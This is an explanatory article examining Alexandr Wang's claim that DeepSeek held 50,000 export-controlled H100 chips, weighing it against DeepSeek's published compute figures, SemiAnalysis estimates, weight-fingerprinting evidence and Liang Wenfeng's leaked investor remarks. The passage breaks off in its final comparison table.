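# Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100 GPUs

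## What did Wang say, and where did the number come from?

On 23 January 2025 Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2022 to 2024, and US rules barred its sale to China. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and had said it used weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If Wang was right, DeepSeek was also hiding a very large stock of chips it should not have had. Wang presented the number as his understanding and gave no evidence for it.

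Wang's claim is about DeepSeek's fleet, meaning all the chips the company could use for research, training and serving its users, and about whether those chips were legal. DeepSeek's own figure of 2,048 chips, which Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* repeats, is for one training run, the single computation that produces a model, so both numbers could be true.

### The companies, the chips and the rules

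Wang founded Scale AI in 2016, when he was a 19-year-old student. The company sells training data, the labelled or expert-written examples that AI models learn from, and its customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any US restrictions, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. High-Flyer funded the lab itself because outside investors showed little interest. The two still share staff and computing power, so estimates of "DeepSeek's chips" often include the hedge fund's.

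All the chips in the dispute are Nvidia GPUs, the kind of processor on which companies train and run most AI models. The A100 belongs to an older generation than the H100, H800 and H20, which all belong to the Hopper generation. They differ a good deal, as Patel and colleagues and *DeepSeek*, a report by the German technology site heise, explain.

| Chip | Generation | Compared with the H100 | Sale to China in January 2025 |
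|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Before Hopper | Older and slower | Barred since October 2022 |
| H100 | Hopper | – | Barred; never legal there |
| H800 | Hopper | Same computing speed, slower links between chips | Barred since October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | Far less computing speed, full-speed links, ample memory | Legal |

The dates in the last column come from two rounds of US export controls, which require a licence to sell certain chips to China. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, a Washington think tank, described their history in *DeepSeek* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee that April. The controls of 7 October 2022 applied to chips that passed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. Chips that passed only one stayed legal, and officials assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design such a chip.

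Nvidia builds redundancy into its chips to work around manufacturing defects, and it can modify them after they leave the production line. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power. The result was the A800, which it could legally sell in China. The H800 was the equivalent for the H100. Former officials told Allen that the US government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year came to more than $9 billion.

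A Chinese lab could legally buy H800s for about a year, and could still buy H20s on the day Wang spoke. Neither the lab nor its subsidiaries abroad could ever legally buy H100s. Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s therefore implies that someone evaded the export controls on a very large scale. A claim that it had 50,000 Hopper chips would not imply this, because the H800 and H20 are Hopper chips too.

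### The interview

CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Wang at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The GoTranscript and VoiceTube transcripts agree on the key wording. That day, Scale had released Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from the hardest questions that scientists and mathematicians could supply. Wang said DeepSeek's model scored at or near the top.

Sorkin found this surprising. Chinese executives had been telling him all week that they were close behind the Americans with "one hand tied behind our back", because they had better algorithms and did not need the most powerful chips. When he asked whether they were right, Wang said "Yes and no", and that the Chinese labs had "more H100s than people think". Sorkin explained that these were the top Nvidia chips, the ones China was not supposed to have. Wang agreed and said, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s."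 He said DeepSeek "obviously" could not talk about them because they were against the export controls.

He then predicted that the controls would limit the Chinese labs from then on, whatever they already had. Wang did not explain why rules that had failed to stop 50,000 H100s would stop later shipments. Sorkin next asked how Wang ranked the leading models, and neither man brought up how Wang knew about the H100s.

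CNBC's own article on the interview left out the number. It said only that Wang believed China had significantly more H100s than people may think. The article survives in a repost, Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025).

### How the hedge disappeared

Some other outlets reported the claim carefully. The Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) kept the words "my understanding" when quoting Wang. Sherwood News wrote that Wang "suspected" DeepSeek of having the chips, and described most of the doubts about the company as speculation.

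Some other reports left out Wang's hedge. Saleem wrote in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that Wang had "declared" the number, and began the quotation just after the words that qualified it. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, went further and wrote that Wang had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of banned chips. It also put a shortened and reworded version of his sentence in quotation marks.

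Some reports changed the claim. Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (2025) presented it as an accusation that DeepSeek had trained its latest models on the H100s, and contrasted it with the company's account of its training run. Wang had said nothing about training. TechPowerUp attributed the figure to DeepSeek's own chief executive, which would have made it an admission. Headlines like TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO*, which don't specify whose CEO, make that mistake easy to understand.

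The best-known endorsement came from Elon Musk. On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell 16.9%, he replied only "Obviously" to a clip of the interview on X. He gave no source either. Musk runs xAI, which competes with DeepSeek and buys data from Scale. *Tesla's Musk suggests DeepSeek 'obviously' has more NVIDIA GPUs than claimed* (Investing.com, 2025) presented his reply as a suggestion that DeepSeek might have 50,000 "Hopper GPUs", then gave Wang's figure as 50,000 H100s without distinguishing between the two.

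In a statement that Sherwood News quoted, Nvidia praised R1 and said that DeepSeek's work showed what a lab could do with computing power that was "fully export control compliant". This does not disprove Wang's claim, although people took it as a rebuttal. Nvidia was commenting on how DeepSeek made its models, and did not say how many chips the company had or that all of them were legal. Nvidia also had good reason to want its products to be used legally, and a manufacturer may not know where smugglers have taken its chips.

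### A likely source

The most plausible account of the number's origin came from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson said he did not know where Wang got his information, but guessed that it came from a November 2024 post on X by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Patel had written that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". H800s are also Hopper GPUs, as Thompson pointed out, so the post did not imply that DeepSeek had broken any rule.

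Heise also suspected a misunderstanding. By the time of its report, SemiAnalysis had published a fuller estimate of 50,000 GPUs that combined H100s, H800s and H20s, with H100s in the minority. Someone who heard that total and used "H100" loosely for all three would say roughly what Wang said.

A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. The number is the same, and Patel's post came about two months before the interview. The mistake is also easy to make, and Investing.com made it four days after the interview. In SemiAnalysis's analysis of 31 January, Patel and colleagues wrote that 50,000 Hopper GPUs is "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They did not name Wang, but they probably had him in mind.

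Still, this is an inference, since nobody has shown that Wang read the post. He may have heard the figure privately from someone with better information than Patel, because Scale worked with most of the large American labs, whose staff take a close interest in what their competitors are running. Fifty thousand is also a round number that two people could reach separately.

The difference affects how credible the claim is. If Wang was repeating Patel, he added no evidence and got the type of chip wrong. If he had a separate source, there were two estimates of the size of DeepSeek's fleet, and their rough agreement would be some evidence for the total. But Wang would still be the only source for the claim that the chips were all H100s, which made his remark newsworthy, and the analysts who had published the most on the subject disagreed with it.

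### The argument from secrecy

Wang said that DeepSeek had the chips but could not talk about them, which would explain the lack of evidence. Allen took this possibility seriously in his testimony. He told the subcommittee that admitting to training on H100s would mean confessing to activity illegal under US law, so a company that had done it would have an incentive to conceal it. There was also a supply of smuggled chips. Allen's industry sources said that large-scale smuggling of H100s into China was under way by early 2024, and in mid-2024 journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks.

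DeepSeek's silence about H100s neither refutes nor supports Wang's claim. The company would keep quiet if it had 50,000 of them and would have nothing to report if it had none. Since the silence is about equally likely in both cases, it should leave anyone's estimate roughly unchanged.

DeepSeek had already come fairly close to denying that it had H100s, as one might expect an innocent company to do. According to McKenna, it said that it had access only to H800s and the older A100s. This is weak evidence, because a company hiding H100s would say the same.

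Evidence that would look different in the two cases could change the estimate. Allen mentioned one example, Thompson's argument that DeepSeek's engineers had put great effort into getting around slow links between chips, which are a weakness of the H800 but not of the H100. Allen thought this was strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but added that it could not show that the company had no other chips. A black market in smuggled chips makes Wang's claim possible, but Sherwood News reported that there was no evidence of DeepSeek buying from it.

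### Wang's interests and later statements

Wang had a business interest in how people explained DeepSeek's success. Scale's customers were DeepSeek's competitors, and they looked better if DeepSeek had caught up by using hidden chips than if it had better engineers. Scale also had a Pentagon contract to build AI tools for military planning, and talk of a race with China was good for that business. Two days before the interview, Scale had taken out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post saying that America must win the "AI war", and Wang had sent Donald Trump a letter on the same theme. By April, Wang was familiar enough in Congress that a Republican member told him, "You're becoming a regular up here," The Japan Times reported.

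Some of what Wang said did not obviously serve his interests, though. In the same interview, he told a large audience that a Chinese model was as good as anything his own customers had made, which hardly helped them. Scale also sells data, not chips, so its commercial pitch works best if data decides the race, and claiming that DeepSeek had a secret hoard of H100s is not an obvious way to make that case. Wang's interests are a reason to want a source for the number, but not a reason to think he made it up.

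On 9 April 2025, Wang (2025) submitted a written statement to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that compared China with the United States. He wrote that China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were tied on algorithms. He credited export controls with helping to preserve the American lead in computing "for the time being". The comparison includes no estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had.

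On 1 May, Gregory Allen, who had discussed the H100 question before Congress in April, interviewed Wang at CSIS and asked for his views on export controls. In his answer, Wang brought up DeepSeek himself as an example of a Chinese lab that had matched the American frontier with "many fewer computational resources" (CSIS, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). He attributed its success to algorithms and data. Neither man mentioned the 50,000 H100s in that exchange.

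Wang's emphasis had changed a good deal since January. When Sorkin asked him then whether Chinese labs were really managing without the best chips, Wang answered that they had more of them than people thought. In May he offered DeepSeek as proof that chips were not everything. The May remark did not retract his earlier claim, because a lab with 50,000 H100s would still have been well behind the largest American companies. Fortune (2025) put xAI's cluster in Tennessee alone at 100,000. Wang left Scale for Meta in June 2025, and it is unclear whether he has discussed the number since.

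## What did DeepSeek say it used, and do the figures add up?

DeepSeek published its main figures a month before Wang's interview, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is the general-purpose model from which the company built R1. DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final stage, which turns the model into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

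At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek did not pay this rent, since it mostly runs its own data centres, as Patel and colleagues point out. The V3 report states that the figure covers only the official training run, and excludes the earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report gives no figure for that earlier work, and does not say how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

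A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives the same 2,048 chips, but this is the company repeating itself and adds no evidence.

### Checking the arithmetic

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted these numbers. One way to test them is to estimate how much computation V3 needed and check whether the chips could have done it in the reported GPU hours. If DeepSeek had left out a large share of those hours, each chip would appear to have worked implausibly fast.

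Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six operations go on processing the token, and four on working out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that it consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for any one token. That leaves 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is:

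6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Dividing that total by 2.664 million GPU hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion a second for 16-bit numbers, a usual format for training, and the H800 computes at the same speed. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 35% of their peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. Their maximum speed was even higher than this peak, because V3 did most of its heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed.

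People became suspicious when they compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama, about 11 times V3's total, though Llama performed no better. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so each chip did about the same amount of work per hour in both cases. V3's chip hours are therefore what one would expect for a model of that design. How DeepSeek got such a good model out of so little computation is a fair question about algorithms and data.

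Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but this check also relies on the number of training tokens, for which outsiders have only the company's word. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, it would have needed about twice the computation, and the sum above would come out the same. DeepSeek's account is therefore consistent, but this check can't establish that it is true.

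GPU hours also do not determine the number of chips. On 2,048 chips, pre-training would take about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. On 50,000 chips, the same work would take a little over two days, ignoring the efficiency lost in coordinating so many. The calculation also gives the same result whether the chips are H100s or H800s.

### The argument from V3's design

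Ben Thompson's argument that DeepSeek used H800s, which Allen found strong, is based on how the engineers designed the system. V3's specialised parts sit on different chips, often in different servers, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. According to the V3 report, this exchange would have taken about as long as the computation. The engineers therefore wrote scheduling software that let a chip compute on one batch of data while it exchanged data for another. They also sent each token to at most four servers. They dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 processing units solely to moving data, and wrote some of the code for this in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips.

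Thoresson (2025), in *DeepSeek FAQ*, quotes Thompson calling this "an insane level of optimization" that made sense only on H800s. Thompson added that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer of these tricks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly halved the H800's chip-to-chip transfer rate. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* was sceptical about DeepSeek's claimed training time, but also singled out the 20 processing units as the key innovation and accepted that the optimizations worked.

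This is decent evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Twenty units is 15% of a chip, and a lab with faster links would have had less reason to give that up. But "only makes sense" is too strong. In the H800, Nvidia slowed the links between chips inside a server, which the V3 report puts at 160 gigabytes a second. The network between servers is separate equipment and even slower, at 50 gigabytes a second. H100 clusters commonly use the same kind of network, so engineers with H100s would have faced much of the same bottleneck and might have found some of the same tricks worthwhile.

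As Allen noted, none of this rules out other chips. DeepSeek could have run its experiments on H100s elsewhere, and V3's design would look the same.

### Traces in the published weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, described a new method for checking part of DeepSeek's account without relying on the company's word. The method, published in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, looks for traces of the hardware in a model's weights (the values of its parameters), which DeepSeek releases to the public.

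Before training starts, a lab sets a model's weights to random numbers. Software computes these numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that where the numbers go in the model depends on the chip. A GPU splits the job among parallel threads, which take turns filling in the weights. A chip with more processing units uses more threads, so the same numbers end up in different places. The H100, H200 and H800 all have 132 processing units and use 270,336 threads, while the Blackwell chips in the study have 148 or 152 units and use over 300,000.

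Training changes most of these starting values, but some survive almost intact, such as the weights for words that never appeared in the training text. The researchers searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduced these surviving values, then tested each match on weights they had kept out of the search. The method's results matched the hardware that developers had already disclosed for all 24 models where this check was possible.

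V3 matched the Hopper generation, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account. The result doesn't help assess Wang's claim, however, because an H800 and an H100 leave the same fingerprint. Unemployment Labs lists V3's chip as the H800 only because DeepSeek said so.

The study also estimates that V3's training took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure of 2,048. The weights hold no record of how many chips were used, so the researchers calculated the range with the same arithmetic as above, from the amount of training data, a typical rate of work per chip and the length of the run. It therefore isn't independent confirmation of DeepSeek's figure. Halving the length of the run in that calculation would double the number of chips. Owen notes that the researchers say they are not confident in their chip counts.

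The result for DeepSeek's next models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, attracted much more attention. DeepSeek released both in April 2026, and both match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence, and no one has reported one. A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same pattern, so the researchers checked 377 values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. Nvidia's results matched in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The researchers could not rule out AMD in the same way for V4-Pro, but thought it very unlikely because DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

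DePue cautions that the fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting values, and a lab could in principle create them on one machine and train on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law, because a Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in data centres abroad.

The V4 result makes it harder to argue that DeepSeek would never have used a restricted chip. But it is very weak evidence about H100s in January 2025, because it concerns a different generation of chips and a model released 15 months after Wang spoke.

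### R1 and the chips that served users

DeepSeek later disclosed two more sets of figures, one of them for R1, the model Wang was discussing. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the R1 paper published in Nature that September, gives the training cost in its supplementary material. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that this was the first estimate of that cost the company had released, and that the training used 512 H800 chips.

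The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this down in an appendix. DeepSeek used the 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, so these figures add up too.

The sum is so small because R1 started from V3, which was already trained. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this sum comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek also says in the appendix that it ran trials with a smaller model on A100s. By its own account, the company therefore used chips other than its H800s for the kind of preparatory work that the V3 figures exclude.

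The other disclosure covers the chips that answered users' questions. DeepSeek published statistics for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. V3 and R1 ran entirely on H800s, in servers of eight chips each. They used an average of 226.75 servers, or 1,814 chips, and a peak of 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. Another copy of the text, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), gives the cost as $87,072 a day, which equals 1,814 chips running for 24 hours at $2 per chip per hour.

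So DeepSeek had at least 2,224 H800s, somewhat more than the 2,048 in the V3 cluster. The two sets may have been largely the same chips. DeepSeek wrote that it used all its servers to answer users in the daytime and moved some to research and training at night. "All" more likely refers to a pool that the two uses shared than to every server DeepSeek had. If it meant every server, the company would have had only about 2,200 H800s in total, and its researchers would have had none at the busiest times. The statistics do not cover any other chips the company may have had.

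### One run and a whole fleet

A company with 50,000 chips has 1.2 million GPU hours available every day. V3's entire official training would have used less than two and a half days' worth, and the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have been about 4% of the total.

If DeepSeek had that many chips, the best explanation for training its most important model on so few is probably that it used others for research. A lab tries many designs before it commits to one, often several at a time, and DeepSeek said that its figures exclude those experiments. It may also have had chips in several places, or of types that did not suit a training run, such as the H20.

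If all 50,000 were H100s, as Wang said, it is harder to explain why DeepSeek would leave them out of the V3 run and spend months working around the slow links of the H800. The H100s would have been the best training chips it had. DeepSeek may have wanted a run it could describe in public. That is speculation, but none of the published figures rules it out.

Serving users does not explain a very large fleet either, since about 2,200 chips were enough on a day in late February, when DeepSeek was already world-famous. Most of a 50,000-chip fleet would have had to be for research, High-Flyer's trading or some use DeepSeek has not described. But DeepSeek could have told the whole truth about training V3 on 2,048 H800s and still have had the roughly 50,000 Hopper chips that Patel and colleagues estimated.

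## How many advanced chips did DeepSeek have?

The oldest and best-documented part of the fleet is the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. *This 42-Page PDF Really Is Very "Liang Wenfeng"* (Yao, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Liang Wenfeng, who founded both the hedge fund and DeepSeek, described how it acquired them. The fund went from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, and began building its own machine rooms when it outgrew other companies' data centres.

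None of these A100s count towards Wang's 50,000 H100s. DeepSeek's February 2025 statistics on serving users add at least 2,224 H800s. That brings the total to about 12,000 chips, and any higher figure is an estimate.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

The most detailed estimate came on 31 January 2025, eight days after Wang's interview. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the total Patel had posted on X in November. They believed about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. By their account, DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips, kept them in more than one place, and used them for trading, research, training and serving users.

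It is unclear how many of the H20s had arrived. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had orders for "many more H20's", which could mean chips beyond the 30,000 or part of the 30,000 still to come. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in its February 2025 newsletter that Patel put the fleet at "at least 20,000" Hopper chips, half of them H100s and half H800s. This looks like the same estimate without the H20s.

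DeepSeek could have bought most of the 50,000 legally. Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months, and Patel and colleagues say the lag in export controls was the key to how DeepSeek built so large a cluster. But as CSET points out, someone would have had to smuggle in the H100s. So SemiAnalysis contradicted Wang on the number of H100s, but agreed that DeepSeek had a lot of them.

SemiAnalysis's method for counting the chips is behind a paywall. For details, the article refers readers to the Accelerator Model, a product the firm sells to clients. The firm follows Nvidia's supply chain closely and may well have had good sources, but the public can't check them.

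The article cites DeepSeek's job advertisements, which boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use. Employers have reason to exaggerate, though, and 10,000 A100s plus a few thousand H800s would already account for part of that number. Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek left the amount of computing used for R1 out of its paper because the figure would have revealed more GPUs than the company wanted to admit to. When DeepSeek published the figure in September 2025, it was only 512 H800s, a quarter of the V3 cluster. If that disclosure is accurate, this argument for a large hidden stock of GPUs was wrong.

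DeepSeek's serving statistics cast doubt on the figure of 30,000 H20s. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was benefiting from the H20's efficiency at serving users, but a month later DeepSeek reported that it was serving V3 and R1 entirely on H800s. If it had 30,000 H20s, it would have been odd to serve users with H800s, its best legal training chips. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek had far fewer H20s than that, though the chips may still have been on order, High-Flyer may have been using them, or DeepSeek may not yet have adapted its software.

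### How much computing power is that?

Because the H20 is much slower than the H100, 50,000 mixed Hopper chips have a far lower total computing speed than 50,000 H100s. The usual measure is H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. SemiAnalysis's article does not give this figure, but it is easy to work out.

Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's 990 trillion. The H800 matches the H100. If all 30,000 H20s had arrived, the fleet comes to:

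10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100-equivalents

This is about half of what Wang claimed. High-Flyer's A100s, each worth a little under a third of an H100, would add the equivalent of roughly 3,000 H100s. Without any H20s, the Hopper total falls only to 20,000, so the doubt about their delivery makes little difference to DeepSeek's training capacity. Removing only the 10,000 H100s would lower the total much further, to 14,500, and they have the least public evidence of any part of the estimate.

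The conversion understates how useful H20s are for serving users. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters and the conversation so far from memory. Memory speed is often the limit, and the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. It loses this advantage when a user submits a long document, because processing the input is mostly computation. For serving, 30,000 H20s might therefore do nearly as much work as 30,000 H100s, and Wang's 50,000 would be about right as a measure of capacity. But Wang was explaining how a Chinese lab had built such a good model, so 24,500 is the fairer comparison.

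### Could High-Flyer have paid for it?

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. Glenn Luk, who writes about Chinese business and technology, objected that the sums in SemiAnalysis's cost table contained errors and that a fund that managed $7 billion to $8 billion could not have paid for such a fleet.

The errors in the table matter little for the number of chips. SemiAnalysis presumably calculated the cost by multiplying its chip counts by prices, so a mistake in the multiplication would change the cost but not the counts. The $1.6 billion works out at $27,000 to $32,000 a chip, depending on whether it includes the A100s, which is a reasonable price for a chip with its share of a server. But because the $1.6 billion was presumably calculated from the chip counts, it doesn't independently support the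 figure of 50,000.

Luk's point about money is better. The $7 billion to $8 billion belonged mostly to the fund's clients, and High-Flyer could spend only what it earned from managing it. If it charged the traditional hedge fund fees of 2% a year plus a fifth of any profit, and made its clients 15% a year, it would have earned about $400 million a year on $8 billion, before salaries and tax. The servers alone would have taken four years of that income. High-Flyer's real terms and returns may have been quite different, and it could have borrowed or traded successfully with its own money. But the purchase would still have been a very heavy commitment for a company that size.

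Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say they "believe" the 50,000 figure, but are "confident" only that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware. At the prices above, $500 million buys 16,000 to 19,000 chips. CSET thought DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion on its chips and earlier research combined.

Liang later turned out to have a great deal of money. In mid-2026, DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Tencent Tech's *Four Hours, 118 Answers* reports that Liang put in 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) himself, and Momentum Works (2026), a Singapore consultancy, also gives his share of the round as 40%. That contribution is more than SemiAnalysis's estimates for buying and running the whole fleet combined.

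This weakens Luk's argument, since Liang may have had some of that fortune in 2023 and 2024, when DeepSeek would have been buying H800s and H100s. But it doesn't show that Liang did. R1 made DeepSeek famous and extremely valuable, so by 2026 Liang could have borrowed against a stake that few outsiders had wanted in 2023. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) put Liang's net worth at $36 billion, more than double what it had been before the firm's latest funding round. Any money Liang still had in 2026 also hadn't been spent on chips in 2023.

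DeepSeek's audited accounts could show what it had spent on equipment by the end of 2024. Fan and Li report that the company has begun preparing to list on the stock market and may file in 2026, and a prospectus normally includes several years of audited figures. These might not identify the types of chip or include anything that High-Flyer owned.

### What Liang told investors

On 20 May 2026, during the funding round, Liang spoke to investors online for nearly four hours. In July, a 42-page transcript spread through Chinese social media. In it, Liang is quoted as saying that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, and that many more machines might still be on their way. He also says that the company's total computing power had been fairly small in 2025 and was now expanding very aggressively, almost entirely with Nvidia chips.

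The transcript is not reliable in every detail. Huxiu's *"Record of Liang Wenfeng's Talk" from a WeChat Group* (2026), which published the text, says that software transcribed the recording and an AI then edited the text, and warns that names and numbers may be wrong. Yao searched for the original audio but found no public copy. Feng's *Low profile, high AI ambition* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li wrote.

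However, there is good evidence that the meeting took place and that the text is broadly genuine. *What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss in a 3-Hour-44-Minute Closed-Door Meeting?* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek told National Business Daily that the contents were authentic. Tencent Tech, whose parent company had put 10 billion yuan into the round, says it obtained a record of the meeting. Fan and Li's sources said that DeepSeek paused its next round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments to investors, which would be a strange reaction if the text were a complete forgery.

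None of this specifically confirms the chip count. The investor vouched for the record as a whole, and Tencent Tech's section on computing power omits the count, starting with the sentence that follows it in the leaked text. The meeting's host had asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, including the number of chips, so the omission may have been deliberate.

A transcription error is possible but not very likely, since Liang gives the figure of 20,000 twice within a few sentences. Other numbers in the text also make sense. He says that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its AI chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) checked this four-to-one ratio against the hardware and found it reasonable for serving users but too favourable to Huawei for training.

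### What the leak implies for January 2025

If most of the 20,000 H-equivalents arrived that spring, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then. It would also have had fewer than 10,000 in January 2025, when Wang spoke, unless it lost a lot of capacity between those dates. Wang's figure would then be at least five times the true number, and SemiAnalysis's figure of 24,500 H100-equivalents would be more than twice the true number.

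The documented chips, 2,224 H800s and 10,000 A100s, fit under this ceiling at about 5,400 H100-equivalents. Another 30,000 H20s would also fit, since they add only 4,500. SemiAnalysis's figures of 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s do not fit, because those chips alone come to twice the ceiling.

Liang did not define "H-equivalent". He most likely meant an H100, and an H800 or H200 would give the same answer. If he meant an H20, the fleet was far smaller still. None of these meanings supports the higher estimates.

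The difference between SemiAnalysis's count and Liang's could have other explanations. SemiAnalysis included chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, and Liang may have been counting only DeepSeek's. Chips can also leave a fleet in 16 months, through breakdowns, sales or the end of a rental contract. Rented chips are perhaps the most important explanation, because SemiAnalysis wrote of chips that DeepSeek had "access to", which could include H100s in data centres abroad. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, which suggests that it did not rely much on renting, but he may not have counted rented machines among the company's clusters.

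Liang also had some reason to make the number sound small. He was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed their money, and he blamed a shortage of computing power for its lag behind the American labs. He said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, a Blackwell chip. Yao observes that Liang habitually describes his goals as enormous and his company as modest. In the same meeting, Liang said that DeepSeek had started without many chips, although High-Flyer already had its 10,000 A100s. Still, the investors were about to put billions of yuan into the company, so misleading them about its main asset would have been risky.

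If the transcript is accurate, Liang's count is better evidence than Wang's, because Liang was in a position to know. It is less clear that his count is better than SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate, because the two cover different dates and possibly different sets of chips.

### The remark about noncompliant chips

Liang's answer to an investor's question about Chinese hardware also bears on whether DeepSeek's chips were legal. He explained that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did. "We can buy some noncompliant cards," he said, according to the transcript. DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to help it develop its software.

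This is close to an admission, and it fits the allegations of US officials and the traces of Blackwell chips in V4. Transcription software could easily confuse "compliant" and "noncompliant", which differ by a single syllable in Chinese. But the contrast with the internet companies makes sense only with "noncompliant", since those companies could also buy compliant chips.

Liang did not say which chips he meant, when DeepSeek had started buying them, or whose rules they would break, although US export controls are the obvious candidate. He was talking about DeepSeek's options in May 2026. The remark makes it more believable that DeepSeek had some banned chips in January 2025, but it doesn't support any particular number.

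### The estimates compared

The table converts each figure to H100-equivalents where possible. The two smallest Hopper figures cover only part of the fleet.

| Source | Date | Type of chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, on High-Flyer | Bought in 2021 | A100 | 10,000 | About 3,000 | Reported purchase; Liang also gave 10,000 in 2023 |
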